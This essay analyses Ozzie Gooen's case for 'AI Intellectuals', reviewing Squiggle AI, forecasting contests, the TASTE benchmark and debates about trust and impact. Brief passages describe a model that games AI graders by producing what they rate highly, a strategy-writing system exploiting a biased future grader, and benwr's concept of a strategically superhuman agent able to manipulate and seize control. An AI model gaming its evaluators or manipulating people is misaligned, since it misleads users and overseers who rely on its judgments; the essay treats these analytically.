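# Ozzie Gooen's case for "AI Intellectuals" that do strategic reasoning

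## What Gooen means by an "AI Intellectual"

An "AI Intellectual" is Ozzie Gooen's name for a software system that does high-level strategic analysis and makes complex judgments at least as well as respected human intellectuals. Gooen builds software and does research on forecasting and on epistemics, meaning how people or systems form, test and revise beliefs. In 2019 he founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that worked on both until June 2026, when he announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would stop new development. Much of his writing appears on two overlapping web forums. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. LessWrong serves the "rationality" community, whose members want to reason better and many of whom worry about advanced AI.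 On 14 February 2025 Gooen posted *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* to both forums, arguing that people could build AI Intellectuals with AI that already existed and that hardly anyone was trying.

### The tools that came first

The argument came out of about ten years of making estimation tools. In December 2015 Gooen released Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a range of possible values instead of a single number. As he explained in the launch post, *Guesstimate*, the user enters a low figure (the 5th percentile) and a high one (the 95th) for each uncertain quantity. The program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws around 5,000 random samples from each range, applies the formula to every set of samples and shows the spread of the answers. Someone planning a project can enter a range for the length of each stage and see how late the project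 would run in the worst tenth of cases. The blog Boing Boing (2015) covered the tool within days. Gooen complained that effective altruists constantly multiplied uncertain numbers together but rarely calculated how uncertain the product was.

Squiggle is a programming language that does the same job. QURI opened it to the public in 2022 and offered prizes for early experiments through its *$1,000 Squiggle Experimentation Challenge*. But even subject experts struggled with the programming and made errors in their models.

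Squiggle AI, which QURI launched on 3 January 2025, uses a language model to write Squiggle code. The user types a question in ordinary English, and the software sends it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model, with a long description of the Squiggle language. Claude writes a first version of the Squiggle model, and the software runs the code and returns any errors for Claude to fix until it works. Optional further rounds check for suspicious results and improve the documentation. According to *Introducing Squiggle AI*, a full run cost between 10 and 35 cents and usually took under three minutes. One example compares restoring Notre-Dame cathedral with giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. The Squiggle model estimated that a billion dollars would yield 8 million quality-adjusted life years (a year of life in full health counts as one) if given to the malaria charity and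 9,000 if spent on the cathedral.

QURI had not measured how good such estimates were, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of something like a cathedral. Gooen found that building a model now took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two or three hours, but he warned that the outputs were often highly overconfident and that separate runs on the same question could reach very different results. Even so, the launch post treated cost-effectiveness estimation as part of "strategic decision-making" and concluded that language models could be made to do that more general work too. Six weeks later, this was the main claim of the post on AI Intellectuals.

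### The thesis

Posts on these forums often open with an "epistemic status", a short note on how much readers should rely on the text. In his, Gooen describes the post as a collection of thoughts from the last few years, lightly edited with Claude, and puts off the "hard data" until people have agreed on the basic shape of the discussion. So the post is a position paper, and most of its support comes from analogy and his own experience. It drew little response. One LessWrong reader stopped reading because a paragraph sounded as if a language model had written it, and Gooen said he found this frustrating.

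Gooen argues that work on AI Intellectuals is neglected, important, tractable with current AI, and relatively safe. Few groups pursue it, and better strategic thinking would help in many fields, including AI safety. He considers it relatively safe because it doesn't require any "particularly scary advances." Effective altruists usually use the first three criteria to judge whether a problem deserves more money and people. Gooen adds the fourth because his readers worry about making AI more capable.

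Gooen uses the phrase "existing AI technologies" to mean something like a larger-scale Squiggle AI, in which developers add better prompts, software and checks to an existing model. If that is enough, the work is feasible and fairly safe, but both claims weaken if it needs a much more powerful model.

The claims that this work is important and that it is neglected are in some tension, because one would expect technology companies to pursue anything both valuable and achievable. Gooen responds that good judgment earns less, and earns it more slowly, than people suppose. This explains the neglect but somewhat weakens the case for importance. In the comments, he also writes that he expects there to be plenty of tractable, valuable and safe work in the area, but that he is "much less sure about exactly what that work is".

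### The definition and the sample questions

Gooen says an AI Intellectual can conduct high-level strategic analysis, make complex judgments, provide insights comparable to those of human intellectuals, and engage in sophisticated research and decision-making. These four abilities overlap a good deal, and the third is really a standard for the other three. He names the people who do this work now: executives and management consultants, hedge fund managers, think tank researchers, political strategists, professional critics, academics and authors of nonfiction. The abilities might also end up inside general-purpose AI systems, with no separate product called an intellectual.

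Gooen wants an AI Intellectual to be trusted as well as capable. People should come to respect its conclusions at least as much as those of the most credible human experts, because of its record and not because it sounds authoritative. Meeting this standard therefore depends partly on how people judge the system. It could reason superbly and still fall short if nobody had found a way to tell.

The sample questions give a better idea of the range:

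- What strategic mistakes is Microsoft making, if the aim is to maximise its market value?
- Which public companies would gain most from firing their CEOs?
- Which systems of government do most for economic development?
- How should people divide resources between different domains to do the most good?

Gooen gives these as one list, but they mix forecasts, causal claims and value judgments, and a system could be good at one of these and poor at another. The question about CEOs is partly a forecast of where a company's share price will stand in two years if its board dismisses the chief executive this year. Anyone can write that forecast down and score it later. But the question also contains a causal claim, that the shares would have done worse had the executive stayed. The later price can't settle this because we never see what would have happened otherwise. Comparing companies that fired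 their CEOs with companies that kept them helps only a little, because boards mostly fire CEOs when the company is already doing badly.

The question about government is almost entirely about cause and effect, and there are at most a couple of hundred countries to use as evidence. The Microsoft question is easier in one respect, because Gooen specifies the goal.

The question of how to do the most good has no fixed goal. Two people can agree on every forecast and every causal estimate and still disagree about how much a hen's suffering counts against a child's schooling. One can check whether a system weighs such things consistently, or whether thoughtful people accept its weights after hearing the reasons, but no later event will show that a weight was wrong, as a share price can for a forecast. In the cathedral example, Squiggle AI reached its figure of 9,000 by counting the benefits of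 tourism, so a person who values Notre-Dame for some other reason could reject the result without disputing the arithmetic.

Gooen's demands are modest in other ways, as he explains in a comment under the post, repeating what he had told Alexander Gordon-Brown, who had challenged him on a similar point on Facebook. For the uses he has in mind, the system can be slow and fairly expensive, at perhaps $10 an hour to chat with, and it need not excel in any specific discipline. For $10 to $100, it might produce the equivalent of one essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose long blog posts on science, medicine and politics are widely read in these communities, on any topic he could write about. That is very roughly thirty to a thousand times the price of a Squiggle AI run, which would allow much more searching, checking and redrafting per answer. Gooen is describing a careful generalist,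 and a specialist might still find its work thin.

### Advisers and agents

Several people were exploring the same idea under other names, and Gooen hoped they would eventually agree on terms. The closest concept is the "wise AI advisor" of Chris Leong, who writes on AI safety. In the introduction to the series *Wise AI Wednesdays*, Leong distinguishes such advisors from "agents that act directly in the world", and Gooen's systems also advise rather than act directly. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber, who has served on QURI's board, uses the phrase in much the same way, envisioning systems that are wise but "still not fully autonomous".

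Leong and Gooen differ over where the quality should come from. In *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong considers imitation the most promising approach. A lab would choose people it considers wise and train a separate model on demonstrations from each, ideally without reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. The outcome would then depend mostly on whom the lab chose to copy. Gooen prescribes no training method and wants people to judge the system by its performance, so an AI Intellectual could disagree with every admired thinker and still earn trust by being right more often. Leong also has larger hopes, suggesting in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* that AI labs should perhaps aim for runaway growth in wisdom instead of the runaway growth in intelligence they now pursue.

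"AI for epistemics" is a field that Lukas Finnveden mapped in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Part of the field is about making AI systems better at finding the truth. The rest concerns what society does with their findings. There, Finnveden discusses independent evaluators who would report on how truthful popular AI systems are, and laws against paying a developer to make its AI favour the payer. An AI Intellectual belongs to the first part, as an example of what Finnveden calls "ambitious epistemic assistance". This category covers flexible work such as policy analysis and excludes narrow tools such as one that automates highly structured literature reviews.

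Finnveden also gives a reason, missing from Gooen's post, to treat this kind of work separately. He contrasts understanding the world (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) with building new technology (coding, robotics, AI research). Builders usually get quicker and clearer feedback, can make more precise mathematical models, and can split a problem into specialised pieces. People trying to understand the world have to combine messy evidence from many disciplines and correct for political bias. If the two call for different methods, developers might be able to improve work on understanding the world without speeding up new technology as much. Finnveden suspects this would be good, since new technologies bring accidents and misuse, but says he is not confident.

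Forethought's later exploratory note, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), considers how AI systems in general should behave when people consult them about important choices. This scope fits Gooen's guess that the adviser's role might not stay with a separate product.

An AI Intellectual is different from a "strategically superhuman agent", a term the LessWrong user benwr introduced in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post about when humanity would have lost control to AI. Benwr defined it as an AI agent better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, which includes persuasion, manipulation, building coalitions and acquiring resources over a span of years. In the comments, Gooen questioned whether humanity would have lost control if the agent were a small one running on his laptop with little money to spend. Benwr replied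 that the definition concerns action, not reasoning, so an agent on a laptop qualifies only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. By that standard, an AI Intellectual could reason about strategy better than any human and still not be a strategically superhuman agent, because it has no budget, staff or authority to carry out its plans.

The distinction is therefore between advice and action. Gooen says in his comments that good epistemic systems need little agency or power and that developers can restrict them heavily. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because his definition includes "decision-making" and he grants that an AI Intellectual could be quite useful as a component of certain AI agents. An adviser also persuades simply by giving advice, and benwr counts persuasion among the strategic skills.

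### The six objections

Gooen sets out his case as answers to six beliefs that he thinks mistaken. He attributes none of them to a named opponent, and he suspects that most are not the real reasons for people's doubts or lack of interest. In brief:

1. *Making a trustworthy AI Intellectual is incredibly hard.* Gooen answers that the analysts his readers trust most rely mainly on public information and careful method, which software can plausibly reproduce, and that there are meaningful ways to test the results.
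2. *Humans have some "secret sauce" that AI cannot replicate.* He has heard many candidates, such as original ideas or the handling of deep uncertainty, finds none of them clearly correct, and says he would bet against their being the limiting factor.
3. *AI Intellectuals will be useless until they suddenly become revolutionary.* He expects gradual improvement with some use at every stage, much as driver assistance came before self-driving cars.
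4. *A trustworthy AI Intellectual would be incredibly powerful.* He thinks that few people seek out or act on accurate analysis, so that better analysis would change the world slowly.
5. *Such a system is inherently dangerous.* He finds it plausible that a "2x AI intellectual", about twice as effective as the top human intellectuals, would also be safer to take advice from than they are.
6. *Delegating to AI means losing control.* People already leave the design of their computers to engineers, he replies, and what matters is whether the delegation serves their interests.

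## Whether strategic judgment can be automated and tested

Gooen gives four main reasons for thinking that a trustworthy AI Intellectual would not be incredibly hard to build. He says that trusted intellectuals work mostly from public information, that AI already does other work of similar complexity, that business executives are weaker strategists than people assume, and that at QURI, a little extra software improved language models a great deal.

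### The case that it is feasible

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen names Scott Alexander, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and top forecasters as trusted intellectuals. They rely on public information, so an AI system wouldn't need contacts in government to write a good essay on policy. But millions of people can read the same documents as Alexander, and very few could write his essays. The difference must lie in the method, and having public inputs doesn't make the method easy to copy.

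Gooen compares strategy to software engineering, medical diagnosis and personalised teaching, and sees no clear reason why it should be harder to automate. AI does far more of this comparable work now than it did in February 2025, but it still falls short on some ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. Because Epoch does research and analysis, these tasks are probably closer to an AI Intellectual's work than most benchmarks are.

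Gooen also writes that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy. He infers that companies choose them for many other skills, and that AI could fairly easily help or outperform them at strategy. He cites no source for the figure, and the inference is weak even if the figure is right. A board might choose a chief executive for a few big decisions that take up little of the job. The other 80% of the work may also inform the strategy. An executive who reviews the factories learns which plans the staff could carry out, and little of that knowledge is public. Gooen also wants people to trust an AI Intellectual as much as they trust the most credible experts, so outperforming executives wouldn't be enough.

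The last reason is his own experience of building tools such as Squiggle AI. He had tried to list the other tasks an AI Intellectual would need to do, and all of them seemed "very doable" as software projects. This was only an impression, since QURI had not measured the quality of the estimates. Later work by others gives the claim better support. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes systems that usually consist of an ordinary leading model inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to hand off parts of the job. They do more work than a chatbot, so they are slower and more expensive. Their design is very close to what Gooen had in mind, although the models inside the scaffolds have also improved a lot since he wrote.

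### The "secret sauce"

Gooen's second target is the "secret sauce" argument, which he takes to cover at least the years before transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). He has heard that AI can't:

- handle deep uncertainty
- come up with questions as well as answer them
- generate truly original ideas
- generalise moral claims
- understand human values as well as individual people do
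- avoid chasing proxy measures in ways that humans don't.

He doesn't argue against these one by one. He says only that he has rarely seen anyone argue for them rigorously.

The claim about original ideas has fared worst. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model had found that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The credit is disputed, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. *anaguma's Shortform*, on LessWrong, says Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained on those sessions. OpenAI denies having seen the work. The dispute over where the method came from makes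 the result a less clean test of originality, but nobody had published a proof before.

Results like this changed the mind of at least one sceptic. In 2025 Robert de Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew that argument because AI was now solving important open problems in mathematics. (By then he was working with an AI forecasting company.)

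Ideas are easier to test in mathematics than in strategy. A system can try thousands of ideas for a proof and use a proof checker to reject the ones that fail. There is no equivalent checker for a system that produces a thousand original strategies for Microsoft, so someone still has to pick the good one.

The claim about questions has more support. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the concrete approaches. Proposals scored higher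 the more they resembled human work, so a better question that no human had asked would score lower. Both results still fit a weaker version of the claim, that AI can come up with questions but chooses them less well than it answers them. This matters for an AI Intellectual because much of strategy is deciding which question to work on.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), one of the intellectuals Gooen trusts, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but "very low wisdom". He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, a proxy that may not match what the user wanted. This is a serious fault in an adviser, but it hardly shows that the model lacks some human essence, since people also work to proxy measures, as when teachers teach to the test.

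### The problem of checking answers

A more substantial objection is that AI gets good only at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Developers can train a model on such tasks by letting it try many times and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic test, but nobody has an automatic test for a ten-year strategy.

The first of Gooen's two replies is that parts of coding are also hard to check. Models have become better at writing simple, elegant code, documenting it well, fitting it into a larger program and making it easy to maintain, though no test settles how well they do any of these. This is good evidence that skill can spread from checkable work to closely related work that can't be checked. It is less clear how far it can spread, because tangled code soon breaks, whereas a bad theory of economic development can survive for decades.

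Gooen's second reply is that people can test strategic ability, and he lists several ways to do it. He adds that human intellectuals' answers to speculative questions are also hard to check. He grants that these intellectuals are arguably still better than AI at hard-to-check work, but thinks they are weak enough at it for AI to beat them.

In one of Gooen's stronger tests, an AI system predicts how particular experts would answer a strategic question after deliberating. This measures how well the system understands informed opinion. It can't show whether the experts are right, and a system with better judgment than theirs would lose marks when its answers differed from theirs.

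Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built something very close to this test. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, four to each prompt, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. An AI model must pick the proposal that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

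This result can't refute Gooen, though it looks bad for him. He had written that he could imagine near-term AI giving more trustworthy analysis of AI safety strategy than current researchers do, and the test takes those researchers' opinions as the standard. Baig and colleagues report that before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers could talk to a colleague and the models couldn't. And with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

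Part of the models' trouble was also that they dwelt on how well a proposal answered its prompt, though the instructions told everyone not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it got most of the other 18 wrong. When the experimenters removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

Gooen also suggests strategy games such as Civilization V, in which each player leads a society from ancient times into the space age. Such games test planning over hundreds of turns against rivals, and they have a definite winner. Researchers can replay them as often as they like, which nobody can do with a company or a country. But the games have fixed rules and their designers have decided what counts as winning, while Gooen's question about how to do the most good has neither fixed rules nor an agreed definition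 of success.

**Forecasting.** Here the evidence has moved strongly in Gooen's favour. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI bots and professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the bot team against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
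| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Gooen published his post in the first quarter of 2025, a quarter in which the bots clearly lost. In summer 2026, the gap was far too small to be statistically significant. But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result depends heavily on which bots' forecasts one uses.

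ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar evidence. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind Squiggle AI at its launch, and 0.102 for a Grok model a year later. The best models were then 0.017 points behind "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, and the institute extrapolated that the models would catch up in November 2026.

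AI models seem to have matched superforecasters sooner than that. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for the fall. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because humans and bots forecast side by side, and they also show a near tie.

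Forecasting contests need questions that can be resolved fairly soon. They test whether a system judges evidence well and whether its confidence matches its accuracy, but not whether it can devise a good plan or say what would have happened under a different one.

Gooen's lighter tests, such as consistency checks, are meant to find faults in the reasoning itself. Gooen notes in a comment that it is easy to ask an AI forecaster the same question under different assumptions. Suppose a system gives a 10% chance of a banking crisis next year, a 60% chance of recession if there is one, and a 20% chance of recession if there isn't. Its overall figure for recession should then be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%. If the system gives 40% instead, at least one of its numbers is wrong. The check doesn't show which one, and a system whose numbers are consistent can still be wrong about all of them.

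Gooen would also compare the answers of larger and smaller models, or of one model with more and less time to think. If the extra size or time helps, the answers it produces deserve more trust. On TASTE, more thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but of the five models that Baig and colleagues tried this on, only Fable 5 improved in both versions of the test. So more thinking doesn't reliably improve judgments that are hard to check.

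### Sanjay's objection and the "table stakes"

The day after Gooen's post appeared, an EA Forum reader called Sanjay was open to the idea that AI might answer questions about Microsoft's mistakes or failing CEOs better and faster than the people who handle them now. But Sanjay worried that such answers aren't easy to test, so people might never gain enough confidence in the system to use it.

Gooen agreed that testing is difficult and replied that people should arguably be just as suspicious of most humans. He expected that the best AI systems would get mediocre results on such tests and that most prominent humans would refuse to take them. He then listed some "epistemic table stakes", the minimum he would expect of a decent system:

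- It forecasts in many fields about as well as Metaculus forecasters who spend some ten hours on a question.
- It shows little logical inconsistency in extensive simulations.
- It flags every claim that its users might dispute.
- It very rarely makes things up.
- Testers have checked it for bias in many situations.
- Other leading AI systems have attacked it to find its weaknesses.
- Forecasts exist of how well it will hold up beside better systems in 10 to 40 years.
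- Its possible conflicts of interest are fully visible.

Bots have now roughly met the first of these, at least on Metaculus-style questions. It is the only one that compares the system's answers directly with events. Most of the others would expose a careless or dishonest adviser, but an adviser could pass them all and still give Microsoft bad advice. Users have to extrapolate from the answers that can be checked to those that can't. People do the same with a doctor or a financial adviser, and Gooen expected that at least "the smarter people" would do it with AI. Sanjay was worried about whether people in general would use the system, so this answers only part of his concern.

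### Letting a future AI give the grade

The forecasts of how a system will hold up decades later come from a broader idea that Gooen describes in the LessWrong comments. An AI system or a person writes a strategy today, and everyone agrees that the most trusted AI evaluator will grade it on a numerical scale in ten years, or once an AI is good enough to do so. Meanwhile, forecasters predict the grade, and people can use that prediction to judge the strategy now.

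Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on pandemic protection. (The figures are illustrative.) An AI system writes two strategies, one to put air filters in schools and one to lobby for better building codes. Forecasters expect the filters to score 60 out of 100 and the lobbying 68, so the foundation chooses lobbying.

Now suppose the future grader gives credit only for effects it can trace, so it takes 15 points off any lobbying campaign. The lobbying still deserves 68, but it will get 53. Forecasters who know this will predict 53, because they are rewarded for predicting the grade. The foundation then buys the filters and ends up with the worse strategy. More accurate forecasters wouldn't help, since they would predict the biased grade more exactly. If forecasters thought there was only a 40% chance the grader had this bias, they would take off 0.4 × 15 = 6 points and predict 62,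 and the foundation would still lobby.

In general, the forecast equals the merit plus the bias that forecasters expect. An unforeseen bias doesn't distort today's advice, although it will reward the wrong forecasters once the strategies are graded. If people do foresee the bias, it distorts the advice immediately, unless they can agree on a different grader. The AI system that writes the strategies can also exploit it. A model with the habit Mowshowitz complains of would fill its plans with effects that are easy to trace.

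### Where data are scarce

In 2026, Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer who has suggested making AI better at strategy as a way to bring about a pause in AI development, raised a related difficulty in a reply to Ben Goldhaber. Current AI learns far less from each example than a person does, and makes up for it by training on far more data. It can therefore surpass people in games, mathematics and coding, where data or feedback is plentiful, but it lags in philosophy and long-term strategy. Wei Dai asked whether good reasoning in those two fields would have to wait for AI that learns as efficiently as humans. If so, Gooen's claim that existing technology is enough would be wrong.

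Goldhaber largely accepted the point. He replied that to get good reasoning ahead of general progress, developers would have to change how AI learns, invest heavily in data and feedback on "good fuzzy reasoning", or build extensive scaffolding around existing models.

Research on AI itself shows much the same divide. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. In both studies,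 the AI received a score after each attempt and could learn from it before trying again. Models do little better than guessing on TASTE, which offers no such feedback.

TASTE also shows how much work it takes to supply the missing feedback. Based on the timings Baig and colleagues give, the researchers spent about 90 hours on rating and discussion to produce 92 usable comparisons. An automatic test of computer code can produce that many results in minutes.

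Scaffolding is cheaper, and Gooen went on to work on it. On 17 December 2025 he announced RoastMyPost, which uses language models to evaluate blog posts. Two days later he proposed "opinion fuzzing", which means sampling a model's judgment many times to explore and reduce its variation. This addresses a weakness he had already found in Squiggle AI, where separate runs on one question could reach very different results. If single answers typically stray 10 points from their average, the mean of 25 independent answers will typically stray only 2, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. But if the model rates confident prose 8 points too high every time, the mean will also be 8 points too high. The TASTE experimenters used a limited form of this averaging. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two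 proposals was swapped, so the experimenters averaged over both orders. Most models still scored close to chance.

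## How much such systems would change, and how fast

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen predicts that AI Intellectuals will improve gradually and that even good ones will change the world slowly. He rejects the idea that they will be all or nothing.

### Gradual progress

Gooen writes that the all-or-nothing belief is especially common in discussions of AI forecasting. Some people argue that AI forecasters aren't needed until they outperform humans, and that human forecasters won't be needed after that. That would be right if every question already had a good human forecast, but hardly any do. A town council deciding whether to build a swimming pool can't hire ten superforecasters, and a slightly worse forecast for a few dollars is better than none. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred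 times cheaper, according to a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum.

Gooen models progress as an S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. His example is the self-driving car. Driving automation runs from Level 1, where the car helps with steering or speed, to Level 5, where it needs no driver, and he says each level has brought concrete benefits. He expects AI to help first with research, ideas and fact-checking, and later with drafts and analysis, while users learn when to rely on it. The first full AI Intellectuals would be mediocre but would still get some use.

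The comparison makes AI advice look a little too good, because a driver notices almost immediately when the car drifts out of its lane, while someone who follows a bad strategy may not find out for years. A partly reliable adviser therefore helps mainly where the user can check its work. The steep part of an S-curve can also look like a jump. For example, the Metaculus bots went from clearly losing to the professionals to nearly tying with them in little over a year.

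Gooen guesses that if transformative AI (TAI) were five years away, reaching both the technical capability and institutional trust would take "perhaps 3 years, or 60% of TAI time left". These two figures agree only for a five-year timeline. If TAI were three years away, a fixed three-year period would leave no time to use a trusted system, while taking 60% of the time left would leave 1.2 years. Faster AI progress would shorten the technical work, but a track record on two-year forecasts would still take two years to build. A fixed period therefore seems more realistic for trust, so short timelines would leave little or no time for the plan to work.

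### Wide use and trust in strategy

AI has spread quickly. By August 2026 Google's Gemini app alone had over 950 million monthly users, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. People adopted AI before it was perfect, which fits the gradual model. But the figure includes people who want a recipe as well as people who want a verdict on their company's strategy, and those who do ask for advice may treat the answer as one opinion among several.

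An organisation that trusted an AI system's strategic judgment might change a major decision because of its analysis. There is little public evidence of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive reports that the ForecastBench results interested senior decision-makers in US national security, but can't share details. Interest is much weaker evidence of trust than reliance would be. Decision-makers apparently also want forecasts that draw on confidential documents, which would require them to trust the system with their secrets as well as trust its judgment.

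Gooen assumes that trust will rise roughly in line with trustworthiness. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter is less hopeful. The reply to an earlier comment there had granted that distrust of the models might hold back some applications, and had suggested tests of "epistemic virtue". The commenter answered that even if an AI system were perfectly fair, half the public might see it as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, in which case better test results wouldn't fix the distrust.

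### Why better strategy might change little

Gooen argues that few people want accurate analysis. The popular voices in his extended circles include Malcolm Gladwell and Elon Musk, and he suspects that the most popular intellectuals are much better at marketing than at research. Confidence attracts an audience more easily than accuracy does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that most intellectuals' claims are suspect and that forecasting systems can do much better, yet those systems remain niche. Gooen thinks many people would take a while to notice if these systems became 50% more accurate.

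The people who do listen to such systems may not gain much either. Conventional wisdom is often decent. When leaders make a major decision badly, the cause is often a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness, and they have ignored somebody who recommended the right move. Organisations also succeed for reasons other than strategy, such as a monopoly or good execution of many details. Gooen suggests that a 20% better "big picture strategy" might add only 0.5% to profits.

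A simple model shows why small gains in accuracy can be worth little. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $3 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 30%.

| Old estimate | Corrected estimate | Effect on the decision | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 65% | none | $0 |
| 29% | 31% | buy the safeguard | 0.31 × $10m − $3m = $0.1m |
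| 10% | 60% | buy the safeguard | 0.60 × $10m − $3m = $3m |

A small correction changes a decision only when the options were almost equally good anyway. In the debate under *Forecasting is Way Overrated*, a grant investigator at the charity Founders Pledge makes the same point from experience and says they know of no consequential institution that could usefully respond differently to 63% and 65%. Finance is an exception. But a forecast helps people choose only among options they have already thought of. A strategic adviser might suggest a better one, so the record of forecasting probably understates what good advice could do.

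The post's author, Marcus, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, disputes that record. Marcus estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, counts Squiggle among the results, and sees hardly any decisions that are demonstrably better for it. In 2025, Gooen wrote that there was "so little actual money" in public forecasting markets, partly because people ignore the estimates. That is now out of date, since Marcus puts trading on prediction markets at around $500 billion a year. But much of it is betting on basketball players or on bitcoin's price over the next five minutes, so Gooen's doubts about the demand for useful analysis still apply.

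The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replies that the most important uses are confidential. In one public example, forecasters in one of the institute's tournaments predicted that AI would soon reach the maximum score on most existing benchmarks. This partly inspired Coefficient Giving, a large funder close to effective altruism that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, to fund better benchmarks. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, argues that philanthropists paid for platforms and research and hardly ever for direct help with decisions. Both have a stake in the answer. If the Swift Centre member is right, the poor results are weaker evidence about how much advice can help somebody who has asked for it.

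### Whether the work is still important

Gooen's modest estimates weaken his claim that the work is important, but less than they first appear to. For a company with $10 billion in annual profits, half a percent is $50 million, and Gooen has in mind a system that costs about $10 an hour. A technology company that could prove such a gain would have plenty of customers. Modest effects therefore can't explain the neglect unless buyers also can't tell good advice from bad, or wouldn't act on it. Gooen is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. In the comments he guesses that a 10% better strategist might make an AI company 5% more effective each year, which is a far larger effect than a 0.5% gain from a 20% improvement.

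The two claims are compatible if most of the value comes from a few receptive users. Gooen expects the rationality and effective altruism communities to adopt such systems early. In the comments he recommends getting the best available reasoning systems quickly and using them to guide AI safety strategy, perhaps without publicising the work much elsewhere. Some people in these communities decide where large sums go. A grantmaker's job is mostly choosing what to fund, and its results don't depend on a monopoly or factories as a company's might, so a 20% better strategy might do nearly 20% more good.

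However, Coefficient Giving had a team that did similar work and closed it in 2025. The team worked on how to prioritise among global catastrophic risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics. When Gooen wrote that he was "a bit sad" about the closure, the team's last leader replied that it had never really achieved "product-market fit". The staff who ran each programme had more expertise and better networks than the central team, and the leadership didn't think the team was on track to answer its most important strategic questions. A separate team worked better in global health, where there was more to gain from reading new literature and building quantitative models.

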